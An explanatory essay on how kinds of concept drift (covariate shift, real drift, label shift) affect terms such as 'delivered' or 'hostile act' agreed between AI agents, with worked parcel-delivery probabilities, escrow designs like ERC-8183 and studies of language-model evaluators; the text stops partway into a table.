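# Concept drift and agreed terms between AI agents: which changes break a shared classification

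## Agreed terms between AI agents and how they are applied

Concept drift is the machine-learning term for a change over time in the relation between the data a model receives and the correct labels for those data. For example, spammers change their tactics, and after a year or two most messages of a sort that a spam filter learned to let through are spam. Agreements between AI agents face a similar problem. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that acts for a person or an organisation, and such programs have begun to buy, sell and make promises to one another. Two of them may agree in March that payment is due when goods are "delivered". In June one of them, or a third party, has to decide whether a parcel left behind a hedge counts as delivered. By then the carriers may work differently, the mix of parcels may have shifted, or the model that makes the decision may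 have been updated. The agreement can come to mean something else in practice even though its wording is the same. Machine-learning researchers distinguish several kinds of drift, including real drift, virtual drift and label shift, and some kinds disrupt an agreed term more than others.

### Commitments

Research on multi-agent systems has a compact notation for promises. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments*, write a commitment as

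C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

which means that the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. Both conditions are combinations of events, joined by "and" or "or", and may include other commitments. A buyer who promises to pay on delivery makes the commitment C(buyer, seller, goods delivered, price paid). A non-aggression pledge between two states whose patrols rely on AI agents has much the same shape: C(A, B, B commits no hostile act, A does not attack B). A's promise lapses once B commits a hostile act.

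All four of these conditions contain words that someone must apply to cases. This is obvious for "delivered" and "hostile act", but it is also true of "paid" (is a transfer that the bank can still reverse a payment?) and "attack". In the notation, each condition is either true or false, and nothing represents the person or program that decides which.

King, Günay and colleagues (2017) address a related problem in *Tosca*, which studies agents that share no memory and learn of events only through messages. In one example, a merchant's quote creates a purchase commitment. If the customer pays within ten time units, the payment "detaches" the commitment, so the merchant now owes the goods. Shipping within five units of the payment discharges it. The commitment expires if the customer doesn't pay in time, and the merchant violates it by not shipping in time after payment. Each agent infers the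 commitment's state from the messages it has sent or received, so the two can reach different conclusions. If a customer pays into escrow, where a third party holds the money, the merchant may not know that it now has to ship. *Tosca* therefore requires commitment alignment, which means that whenever the creditor infers that a commitment is active, the debtor must infer it too. Its method automatically generates the extra messages needed to pass on the missing information.

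In that framework, a "ship" message establishes that shipping took place. But a buyer's agent and a seller's agent could hold exactly the same file on a parcel (a carrier's scan, a GPS position and a photo of a box on a step) and still disagree about whether it was delivered. If only the seller's agent classifies it as delivered, then it, as creditor, infers an obligation to pay that the buyer's agent, as debtor, does not. This is misalignment in King and colleagues' sense, and forwarding messages cannot fix it because no message is missing.

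### Two official definitions

Lawyers have worked on both terms for a long time, and their definitions reduce the room for dispute but do not eliminate it. The main text for international sales is a UN convention, the CISG. Under its Article 31, reproduced in CISG-online's *Art. 31 CISG*, a seller with no other agreed place of delivery delivers by "handing the goods over to the first carrier" if the contract involves carriage. Otherwise, the seller delivers by placing the goods at the buyer's disposal, either where both parties knew the goods to be or at the seller's own place of business. Under Article 58, as given in the CISG Advisory Council's Opinion No 11, the price is due by default when the seller places the goods, or documents that control them, at the buyer's disposal. According to the drafting commentary in CISG-online's *Secretariat Commentary Article 69 CISG*, this happens when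 the seller has done what is necessary for the buyer to be able to take possession. That "normally" includes identifying the goods, packing them and notifying the buyer, but whoever applies the rule must judge what is necessary in unusual cases.

Whether goods have been "delivered" depends as much on the place as on the act. Under most Incoterms, the standard trade terms published by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), the place the parties name determines where delivery happens. Suppose a container sinks halfway across an ocean. If the contract follows Article 31, the seller delivered the container by handing it to the first carrier. But if the contract says "DAP No 123, ABC Street, Importland", one of the ICC's specimen clauses, the seller has not delivered it.

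The US Standing Rules of Engagement of 13 June 2005, whose definitions appear in *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a manual for military lawyers, define a hostile act as an "attack or other use of force" against the United States, its forces or other designated persons or property. The term also covers force used directly "to preclude or impede the mission" of US forces. A patrol boat that pushes another off course at walking pace might or might not fall under that clause. The related term "hostile intent" is even looser. It means a threat of imminent force, and imminent does not necessarily mean immediate. US forces judge imminence on "all facts and circumstances" known to them at the time, and anyone from a general to a private may make the determination. The handbook also warns that coalition partners often understand the right to self-defence differently.

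### Features, labels and verdicts

In machine learning terms, the parcel behind the hedge is a case. Its features (X) are the recorded evidence: the scan, the signature or its absence, the GPS position and the photo. Its label (Y) is the class it belongs to, delivered or not delivered. A verdict is the class that a particular party or model assigns, and a classifier is any rule or model that maps features to a verdict. "Delivered if there is a signature and the GPS position lies within 50 metres of the address" is a classifier, and so is a language model that reads the file and answers yes or no. The judge is the party or model whose verdict counts under the agreement. The baseline for later comparison is the moment of signing, when the parties agree on the term.

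An accurate label can still lead to a wrong verdict, sometimes with terrible results. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) describes how US soldiers in Helmand shot a man crossing a river with a yellow jerry can, a container that Afghans used for water and petrol and insurgents used for bombs. The can was the feature, and "immediate threat" was the verdict. The man turned out to be unarmed and had no bomb-making material on him.

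The features also often don't determine the label. A man digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch, and from a distance the two look the same. The evidence is therefore related to the label by a probability, P(Y|X), which is how likely each label is among cases with the given features. Even the best possible judge will get some cases wrong if it sees only the digging.

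### How an agent escrow decides

Software for payments between agents already does most of this. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, describes how one agent can hire another. The client creates a job with a description in ordinary text, names an evaluator, and then locks the price in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the money. The provider does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a cryptographic hash. From then on, only the evaluator can call "complete", which pays the provider, or "reject", which refunds the client, and its decision can't be appealed. If the evaluator does neither before the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund. The evaluator may be a third party, a program that checks a mathematical proof, or the client itself.

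The standard does not specify how the evaluator should reach its verdict. One participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread, whose test network already ran two evaluators outside the blockchain, argued that the specification should not prescribe how evaluators work. Another pointed out that evaluators have no standard format for what they attest, so nobody can compare the records of two evaluators working on the same type of job. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a different design, an escrow in which the evaluator is optional. In *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), the seller's own order or booking system is authoritative on whether fulfilment occurred, though the parties may add an arbiter to resolve challenges.

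The choice of evaluator can determine who receives the money held in escrow. In *SoK*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models the same rubric and the same 120 answers to users' requests. Human raters had already scored each answer's helpfulness from zero to four. With a pass mark of three, 72 answers were below standard and 48 met it. The 2B, 4B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5 (labelled by size in billions of parameters) approved 57, 28 and 19 of the 72 substandard answers, respectively. They withheld approval from 4, 17 and 19 of the 48 good answers, so the stricter versions also turned down more good work. Sun and colleagues then passed the verdicts of all 14 models, and of two small committees, through an ERC-8183 escrow. In all 3,840 settlements, the escrow distributed the money according to the verdict.

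These error rates come from a sample with equal numbers of answers at every score, and would differ on real jobs. The line between a two and a three is also debatable, but the models' disagreement with each other on identical answers does not depend on the human scores. Nobody could identify a bad approval afterwards from the blockchain record, either. Sun and colleagues show that the record of a submission and an approval can be the same for good and bad work, unless it also contains evidence that ties the work to the task.

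### Four ways to fix a term

The easiest way to agree on a term is to fix only the word, such as "delivered" or "hostile act", and let each party apply its current understanding. Gaston documented the result in a study of four NATO armies in Afghanistan, based on more than 75 interviews. For the Americans, a hostile act included an attack on their forces. For most European armies, it meant an act that harmed the forces or hindered the mission, but expressly excluded an actual attack, which came under self-defence. Usage also changed over time within armies. A senior military lawyer told Gaston that the definition had stayed the same but conditions had changed. In 2002, he would have looked only for a man with a weapon as a sign of hostile intent; later, it could be someone with a phone, calling in mortar fire.

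A frozen classifier is the opposite extreme. The parties store a rule or a model at signing and run exactly that on every later case. This works best for what Sun and colleagues call objective tasks, where a program can check the acceptance condition. In their tests with document hashes, an escrow that acted on whatever the evaluator's address sent paid for all 12 bad submissions, while one that ran the check paid for none. Freezing a language model takes more care, because the model's weights are only part of the classifier. When Sun and colleagues read the same stored model outputs with a more tolerant parser, 91 refunds issued because there was no usable verdict became 67 payments and 24 rejections. Crapis and colleagues see a related danger in hooks, which are optional programs that run before and after each step of a job. They advise against hooks that someone can upgrade once the job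 exists, since the hook's behaviour could then change halfway through.

Freezing the text is a weaker version of this. The ICC urges traders to include the year, as in "Incoterms 2020", so that a judge or arbitrator knows which version applies. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, give every commitment between language-model agents a version number and a completion criterion, and a revision takes effect only once both sides agree to it. The delegating agent still has to interpret the criterion when it checks the evidence, before it releases the other agent from its commitment.

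Parties can also fix a term by a list of decided cases. Article 7 of the CISG calls for uniform application, and UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission, publishes a digest of decisions from the many countries whose courts apply the convention. UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues* sorts decisions on Article 31 by issue, with six under Incoterms. Two agents could similarly agree at signing on verdicts for a few hundred parcels. The list would settle the term for those parcels, but a new parcel would still require a judgement about which of them it resembles.

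The last way is to name an evaluator, as ERC-8183 does, and accept whatever verdict it gives. The parties have then agreed on who decides, but may have agreed on little else. An ERC-8183 job stores the evaluator's blockchain address, and the evaluator's operator can swap the model behind that address without changing it.

### Three failures, and breach

An agreed term can fail in three ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Let f₀(x) be the verdict the judge would have given at signing on a case with features x, and fₜ(x) its verdict at a later time t.

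A changed verdict means that fₜ(x) differs from f₀(x) for the same x. For example, a parcel counts as delivered in March but not in June, although its file is the same. A model update can cause this even if nothing in the world has changed.

Two agents diverge on a case when they give opposite verdicts, and the disagreement rate is the share of cases on which they diverge. Divergence is independent of the first failure. If both agents switch to the same new model on the same day, hundreds of verdicts may change while the disagreement rate stays at zero. If their models differed from the start, the rate can be high even though neither agent has changed anything. Divergence is also broader than misalignment in *Tosca*, which occurs only when the creditor expects more than the debtor admits. If a buyer's agent thinks it owes money that the seller's agent does not expect, the two agents disagree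 but are still aligned.

Rising error is harder to notice. Here fₜ(x) equals f₀(x) for every x, but the share of cases in which the verdict differs from the label grows. Suppose couriers discover that any photo of a box on a doorstep passes, and grow careless about whose doorstep it is. The classifier treats each file exactly as it would have done at signing, both parties get the same answer from it, and buyers pay for more and more parcels they never received. A frozen classifier that both parties run rules out the first two failures and is fully exposed to this one. (The definition presupposes that a label exists apart from the judge's verdict, which a contract that makes the verdict conclusive puts in doubt.)

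A breach differs from all three because the debtor's behaviour changes and the term does not. Pereira and colleagues built a detector for breaches. They count the debtor's steps that bring the goal no closer, such as a truck driving away from its destination, and conclude that the debtor has abandoned the commitment once the count passes a threshold. The goal is a fixed fact in a planning language, for example that box 1 is at airport A2, so nobody has to interpret "delivered". In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) likewise check an agent against a fixed list of true-or-false constraints and count a single violation of a "hard" constraint as a breach. They also compute a score they call drift, which by default gives a weight of 0.6 to non-compliance and 0.4 to the distance between the agent's recent mix of actions and a baseline. This score measures drift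 in conduct under constant rules, which is close to the reverse of concept drift.

When a buyer's agent starts rejecting a seller's parcels after accepting them for a year, the seller can't tell at first whether its couriers have become careless, which would be a breach, or the buyer's agent has a new model that judges parcels differently. One simple test is to resubmit a file that passed in the first month. If it fails now, the agent's judgment has changed, whether or not the couriers have also become careless.

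## Real drift, virtual drift and the competing definitions

Resubmitting an old file can show whether the judge has changed, but not whether the evidence has become less reliable. A photo of a box on a step, for example, may be a worse sign of delivery in June than in March. Machine-learning researchers describe such changes in terms of probabilities and sort them by which probability has changed. They mostly agree on the mathematics but not on the names, so a statement like "virtual drift leaves old verdicts intact" can be true under one definition and false under another.

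### What a concept is

The "concept" in concept drift is whatever a learner is trying to learn. In the older definition, a concept is a set of feature combinations, so a parcel counts as delivered only if it has one of those combinations. This amounts to a function from features to labels, X → Y. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, find this definition too narrow because a man burying a bomb and a man clearing a ditch can have identical features but belong to different classes. They also consider defining a concept by listing the objects that belong to it. But most objects in a data stream appear only once, so the lists for March and June would have few or no members in common, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether the concept had changed.

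Their own choice, which they adopt from Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues (2014) and *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, is the joint distribution of features and labels:

Concept = P(X,Y)

The joint distribution P(X,Y) assigns a probability to every pairing of evidence X and label Y, such as "photo only, delivered". Concept drift occurs between times t and u if Pₜ(X,Y) ≠ Pᵤ(X,Y). Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so the parties to an agreement would have to estimate them, for example by phoning a sample of buyers and asking whether the parcel came.

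The older definition still suits a judge, though not the world, because a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same file is a function, f₀ at signing and fₜ later. Webb and colleagues discuss the drift rate, the probability that the functions at two successive moments give a case different labels. They point out that if the mix of cases is also changing, it is unclear which mix the probability refers to. An agreement could have the same problem. If a judge stops accepting photos, its verdict changes on 20% of parcels when a fifth of them come with only a photo, and on 60% when three fifths do.

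### Three changes to the same deliveries

There are two equivalent ways to split the joint distribution:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

To use the left-hand product, one starts from the mix of evidence, P(X), and multiplies by the probability of each label given that evidence. To use the right-hand product, one starts from the share of each class, P(Y), and multiplies by the probability that a case of that class comes with that evidence. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Real drift is a change in P(Y|X). Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statisticians' word for a feature, as the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains.)

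Suppose that when the agreement is signed, a carrier reports 1,000 parcels as delivered. It has a signature for 800 and only a photo for the other 200. In fact, 99% of the parcels with a signature and 90% of those with only a photo reached the buyer. The overall share is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.972, or 97.2%.

Now the seller wins many customers in the suburbs, where couriers leave parcels on the doorstep and photograph them. Photos rise to 60% of the total. If photos and signatures are each as reliable as before, this is covariate shift. The overall share still falls to 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 93.6%.

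Real drift occurs if photos stay at 20% but couriers grow careless about whose doorstep they photograph, so that only 60% of the photo parcels reach the buyer. The overall share of parcels reaching the buyer then falls to 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 91.2%.

Label shift takes slightly more work. Suppose that a fault at the depot sends more parcels astray and the overall share falls to 90%. Strangers sign for some of the stray parcels and couriers photograph the rest on the wrong doorsteps, in the same proportions as before, so P(X|Y) hasn't changed. At signing, 18.5% of delivered parcels had only a photo (0.18 out of 0.972), as did 71.4% of undelivered ones (0.02 out of 0.028). Bayes' rule then gives

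P(delivered | photo) = (0.185 × 0.90) / (0.185 × 0.90 + 0.714 × 0.10) = 0.70

A photo used to mean a 90% chance of delivery and now means 70%, though no courier has changed how he takes photos.

| | At signing | Covariate shift | Real drift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo only, among all parcels | 20% | 60% | 20% | 23.8% |
| Delivered, among photo parcels | 90% | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Delivered, among signature parcels | 99% | 99% | 99% | 96.25% |
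| Delivered, among all parcels | 97.2% | 93.6% | 91.2% | 90% |
| Photo only, among delivered parcels | 18.5% | 57.7% | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Photo only, among undelivered parcels | 71.4% | 93.8% | 90.9% | 71.4% |

In every scenario, more than one row of the table changes. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, use Bayes' rule to show that if any one of P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) changes, at least one of the others must change too. Much of the disagreement over names arises because two authors can pick different rows for the same change and so name it differently.

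### When label shift is also real drift

Odds make it easier to see what label shift does to P(Y|X). At signing, the overall odds that a parcel was delivered were about 34.7 to 1. After the fault at the depot they are 9 to 1, lower by a factor of 3.86. As long as P(X|Y) stays the same, the odds fall by that factor for every kind of evidence. For photos they go from 9 to 1 down to 2.33 to 1, a delivery probability of 70%. For signatures they go from 99 to 1 down to 25.7 to 1, a probability of 96.25%.

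Label shift leaves P(Y|X) unchanged only if the evidence separates the classes perfectly. For example, if some kind of evidence never accompanies an undelivered parcel, a parcel with that evidence is certain to have arrived, however many others go undelivered. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, construct a case of perfect separation. All members of one class have a feature value between a and b, all members of the other have a value between c and d, and the two ranges don't overlap. A change in the share of each class then meets the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. To distinguish the two, González and colleagues add a condition to covariate shift, that P(X|Y) must change.

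A parcel's features rarely determine its class with certainty, and evidence rarely settles whether an act was hostile. Most label shift therefore changes P(Y|X), which makes it real drift if real drift is defined as any change in P(Y|X). Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) use that definition in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* and note that a change in P(Y) or P(X|Y) can also change P(Y|X). Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, name changes in both as causes of real drift.

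Some textbooks still wrongly say that p(y|x) stays the same under label shift. *Machine Learning Q and AI* defines label shift as a change in p(y) while p(y|x) remains the same, and its example is a spam filter trained on mail that was half spam and then used where only 10% is spam. But a message whose wording gave it a 50% chance of being spam in the training data has only a 10% chance where 10% of mail is spam. The mistake is easy to make because what it means to be spam hasn't changed. González and colleagues say they also found the idea sensible "at first glance", before concluding that P(Y|X) does change.

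### Pure, partial and complete drift

The couriers' carelessness changed P(Y|X) but not P(X), which Webb and colleagues call pure class drift. The new suburban customers changed P(X) but not P(Y|X), which is pure covariate drift. Webb and colleagues use "class drift" for real drift in general, whether or not P(X) also changes, so that they can call one change both class drift and covariate drift. The fault at the depot was both, since the share of parcels with photos rose from 20% to 23.8% and the photos became less reliable.

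Real drift may also affect only some of the evidence. Webb and colleagues call it subconcept drift when P(Y|X) changes for some combinations of features but not all. Their example is a new form of fraud, which changes what a bank should conclude from some transactions but not others. The careless couriers cause subconcept drift, because a signature is still as good evidence as it was before. In full-concept drift, P(Y|X) changes for every combination, as it does with the fault at the depot, although the change for signatures is small.

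Bayram and colleagues treat full-concept drift as another name for "severe" drift, but their formula for severe drift is stricter because it requires the most probable label to change for every case. After the fault at the depot, "delivered" is still the most probable label for photos and for signatures, so the drift isn't severe by their formula. They call drift "fickle" if the most probable label changes for some cases, which doesn't happen in any of the three scenarios. A judge that always picks the more probable label would therefore give the same verdicts throughout but be wrong more often, on 2.8% of parcels at signing and then on 6.4%, 8.8% or 10%, depending on the scenario.

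A new class may also appear, which Webb and colleagues define as a label whose probability was zero at the earlier time and is above zero later. If the carrier opens a network of lockers, parcels that wait there for a week may be neither delivered nor undelivered in the sense the parties had in mind. A learner can add a third class when it encounters one, but the parties to an agreement have to decide what each of them owes when a parcel falls into it. Until they do, the judge must put each locker parcel in one of the two old classes. Bayram and colleagues also list the disappearance of a class and the arrival of a new feature, which here could be footage from a doorbell camera.

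The definition of covariate shift has a gap when data arrive in a region of the feature space that was empty before. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls this change "expansionary virtual drift". If the carrier starts using drones and the only record is a flight log, nobody can check that P(delivered | flight log) is the same as at signing, because there were no flight logs then.

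### How the names came apart

Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, credits the term "concept drift" to Schlimmer and Granger, who in 1986 presented an algorithm that learned step by step from noisy data. In *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* (1993), Widmer and Kubat wrote that the meaning of many concepts depends heavily on an implicit context. In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (1996), they applied "concept drift" to changes in a target concept that follow a change in a hidden context, meaning an unrecorded variable. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces "covariate shift" to a different source, a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

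By 2012 the vocabulary was a mess. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected half a dozen names for the general phenomenon and at least as many definitions of covariate shift. Some of those definitions required P(Y|X) to stay the same and others didn't mention it. In one, by Cieslak and Chawla, covariate shift occurred when P(Y|X) changed, which is the opposite of the usual meaning. (Chawla was also one of the authors of the 2012 paper.)

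Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed the term "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution, with covariate shift, prior probability shift (their term for label shift) and concept shift as its main types. In their scheme, covariate shift can occur only where the features cause the label, as in their example of card fraud, where a user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Label shift can occur only where the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms.

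This condition works badly for parcels. Normally a parcel's arrival leads someone to sign for it, so the label causes the feature. But if the contract provides that a signed-for parcel counts as delivered, the feature causes the label. Under the first reading, the seller's success in the suburbs isn't covariate shift. It changes both P(X|Y) and P(Y), a combination that Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside as rare and currently impossible to solve. Yet it is easy to handle if one splits the joint distribution into P(X) and P(Y|X) instead. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, find no reason to think such changes are rare. Webb and colleagues drop the causal condition because many real tasks mix both directions. Causal direction may well help to predict which factor will stay stable, but it seems a poor way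 to decide which term applies.

The proposal also did not settle what "concept drift" covers. Gama and colleagues write that it primarily refers to a change in the relation between input and target, which would leave out covariate shift. But in a footnote to an earlier version, Gama et al. (2013) say that "real" names one type of concept drift and that the others are concept drifts too. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift: A Review*, chose the broad sense, partly because a growing number of publications used it. They reserve "actual drift" for a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) constant, whereas Khan and Sadaoui treat "actual" as a synonym for "real".

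Webb and colleagues, whose formulas are otherwise clear, add to the confusion. They list "prior probability shift" as a common name for real drift, then criticize Moreno-Torres and colleagues for attaching unnecessary conditions to it, including that P(X|Y) stays the same. In Webb and colleagues' counterexample, products a and b each make up half of the output and each have a 10% defect rate. The maker then halves product a's defect rate. This changes P(Y|X), but it also changes P(X|Y), because product a's share of the defects drops from a half to a third. This is real drift, as in the example of the careless couriers. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it concept shift and never meant prior probability shift to include it.

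"Virtual drift" has suffered most. For Iovine and colleagues, it is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), any change in P(X) qualifies. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) is equally permissive, and offers "covariate drift", "sampling shift", "temporary drift" and "feature change" as synonyms. Žliobaitė reports a usage in which virtual drift is a change in P(X|Y), whether or not it affects P(Y|X). And Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, describe it as a change in P(X) that does not affect P(X|Y). Since P(X) depends only on P(X|Y) and P(Y), the last of these is label shift. Whether a scenario from the delivery example counts as virtual drift depends on whom one asks:

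| Source | What changes in virtual drift | Covariate shift | Real drift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iovine and colleagues | P(X), but not P(Y given X) | yes | no | no |
| *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* | P(X) | yes | no | yes |
| Žliobaitė | P(X given Y) | yes | yes | no |
| Read and Žliobaitė | P(X), but not P(X given Y) | no | no | yes |

Some of this disagreement probably comes from careless notation. *Lyapunov-Stable Adaptive Control for Multimodal Concept Drift* (2025), for example, describes real drift as a change in the distribution of the target given the input, but writes the formula as P(X|Y). Read and Žliobaitė, who define real drift as a change in P(X|Y), may have made the same slip. Even so, two agents that wrote "virtual drift does not reopen the terms" into a contract could end up disagreeing about what "virtual drift" means. They would do better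 to specify which probability has to stay the same.

### Does it matter which kind it is?

Žliobaitė argues that for practical purposes "it is not essential whether the drift is real or virtual", and drops the distinction. She reasons from Bayes' rule that P(Y|X) depends on P(X|Y), so a change in one tends to show up in the other. This is a good argument against the definition she reports, in which virtual drift is a change in P(X|Y), but a weaker one against the strict definition. When photos rose to 60%, P(X|Y) and P(Y) changed together in a way that kept P(delivered | photo) at exactly 90%.

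Žliobaitė's practical point doesn't rest on the formula alone, though. She is writing for people who build learners and want accuracy on the next case. If accuracy falls, they can retrain on recent data, whatever the cause. Covariate shift can reduce accuracy too, since a learner may have trained on few of the cases that have become common. The cause is similarly irrelevant under an agreement that concerns only totals. If the seller has guaranteed that 95% of parcels will arrive, a rate of 93.6% breaks the guarantee, even if photos are as reliable as ever.

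An agreed term is different because the parties apply it to one parcel at a time and expect like cases to get like verdicts. Suppose they agreed at signing that evidence is good enough if it makes delivery at least 80% likely, and a photo met that standard. After the covariate shift, a photo still meets it. The buyer now pays for 64 missing parcels in every thousand, up from 28, because it is bearing the same risk per photo on more photos. It may want a new price, but it has no grounds for saying that photos don't count. After the real drift, a photo makes delivery only 60% likely, so an old verdict of "delivered" based on a photo is no longer a sound precedent for a new parcel with the same kind of photo. (The drift doesn't affect the verdict on the March parcel itself, since what couriers do in June has no bearing on whether that parcel arrived.) After the label shift, a photo makes delivery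 70% likely, so it also fails the standard, and anyone who had classed label shift as "virtual" and therefore harmless would get this wrong.

The remedy also differs. A firm can retrain its own spam filter without anyone's permission, but a party that retrains the judge changes which parcels the other side gets paid for. fₜ then departs from f₀, and that party has in effect renegotiated the terms alone. Under real drift, it has at least a case for retraining and can ask the other party to agree. Under covariate shift, the evidence in any given file supports the same conclusion as it did at signing, so a new verdict on that file needs some other justification.

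The parties may not be able to tell from the files alone which kind of change has occurred. The careless couriers leave the share of photos at 20%, and Souza and colleagues point out that nobody can detect such a change without labels. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise states that real drift is detectable without labels only if P(X) changes too. Even a visible change in P(X) can be ambiguous. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* warns that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Suppose the parties know only that photos have risen from 20% to 23.8% of parcels. If the cause is a few more suburban customers, 96.9% of parcels are arriving, and a parcel with a photo still has a 90% chance of having arrived. If the cause is the fault at the depot, 90% of parcels are arriving, and the chance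 for a parcel with a photo is 70%.

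## What real drift means when the label is agreed

The parties to an agreement partly make the label themselves. Machine-learning researchers usually treat labels as facts that the world supplies and a model tries to predict, such as whether a parcel reached the buyer. But whether a parcel left in a neighbour's hallway counts as delivered depends on what the parties agreed. Similarly, one of Webb and colleagues' examples of real drift is a change in tax law, after which different taxpayers count as "compliant" even if they all keep their books as before. When someone says that P(Y|X) has changed under an agreement, they could mean that the world, the contract or the judge has changed, so it helps to ask which.

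### Evidence, definition and judge

Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, has a notation that keeps these apart. Let z stand for everything there is to know about a case, and x for the part of it that the judge sees. A definition Q assigns the label from the full facts, so y = Q(z), while the judge f has to approximate Q(z) from x alone. For a parcel, z includes where it actually ended up, and x is the carrier's file. It follows that

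P(delivered | x) = Σ P(z | x), summed over every z that Q counts as delivered

This probability can change because P(z|x), the link between evidence and fact, changes. Small (2026) reports in *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* that a driver in Austin, Texas, accepted an order, immediately marked it as delivered and sent an AI-generated picture of the food at the customer's front door. The food never came. If many drivers did this, a photo would be weaker evidence of delivery, even though "delivered" would still mean the same thing.

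Q may change instead, which Lamaakal calls rule-induced concept shift. Suppose a bank's rule treats payments above 5,000 as suspicious, and the bank lowers the threshold to 3,000. A stored payment of 4,000 now has a different correct label, while payments of 2,000 and 6,000 keep theirs. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change in medicine. The criteria for sepsis moved from signs of inflammation (Sepsis-2) to signs of organ dysfunction (Sepsis-3), so the same chart can get a different diagnosis.

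Q can also have a gap that nobody noticed. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. The parcel lockers exposed a similar gap in "delivered".

Suppose the judge's standard changes because a buyer's agent gets a retrained model that requires a signature where the old one accepted a photo. This changes f but not Q or P(z|x), so P(verdict|X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same and, strictly speaking, there is no real drift. But if the contract makes the judge's verdict conclusive, "delivered" means whatever the judge decides. The label is then the same as the verdict, so the new model causes real drift by definition.

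A language model's labels can depend heavily on the definition in its instructions. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, gave three models the same texts under competing definitions of six concepts, including terrorism, assassination and protest. As a control, they paraphrased some definitions without altering the rules. On average, swapping definitions changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model, while paraphrasing changed between 1.4% and 22.2%. Swapping had the larger effect for every concept and every model. The 61.0% is for "fake news", where the texts lacked facts that a definition required and the model gave nearly every text the same label under most of the prompts. For assassination, the Global Terrorism Database's definition and the Red Cross's definition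 of targeted killing led to different labels on 48% to 64% of the texts. Two patrol agents with different definitions of "hostile act" could easily disagree as often. The paraphrasing results suggest that agents given the same rule in different words may also disagree.

### Criterion drift

Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, use "criterion drift" for a change in the loss function, the penalty that a learner tries to minimise in training, while the data stay the same. Their example is a program that learns by trial and error and has one loss for exploring and another for exploiting what it has found. No label's definition changes, so the term does not describe a judge that becomes stricter while the parcels stay the same. Lesort and colleagues add that the learner should always be aware of criterion drift, because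 the algorithm's own choices cause it. A seller who depends on the buyer's judge cannot count on knowing when the judge has changed.

A change in the loss can still make a judge stricter. Suppose the developer penalises a wrongful approval four times as heavily as a wrongful rejection. A judge that minimises the expected penalty will accept a file if delivery is at least 4/(4 + 1) = 80% likely. If the developer raises the ratio from 4 to 19, the threshold becomes 19/(19 + 1) = 95%, and a file with a photo that makes delivery 90% likely no longer passes.

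But a judge can also become stricter while its loss stays the same, for example because stricter people labelled its new training data. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) uses "annotation drift" for changes in labelling when team members leave or someone alters the procedure. That term fits a changed standard better than "criterion drift" does.

### Honest and dishonest couriers

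Even when only the link between evidence and fact has changed, it may not be obvious what has happened. Widmer and Kubat describe a program that learned to recognize when a computer in a cluster was overloaded. Its inputs included the lengths of various queues, but what a given length meant depended on a hidden context, the mix of work the machines were doing, which was not among the inputs.

Couriers can supply a hidden context too. When P(delivered | photo) falls from 0.90 to 0.60, one explanation is that couriers have grown careless. But the same fall can happen without any courier changing his habits. Suppose that photos from honest couriers are right 95% of the time and photos from dishonest ones 20% of the time. If h is the share of photos that honest couriers take, then

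P(delivered | photo) = 0.95h + 0.20(1 − h)

This equals 0.90 when h is about 93%, and 0.60 when h is about 53%. The carrier may simply have hired badly. For 300 parcels with a photo at each time, the figures are:

| | Parcels at signing | Arrived | Parcels later | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
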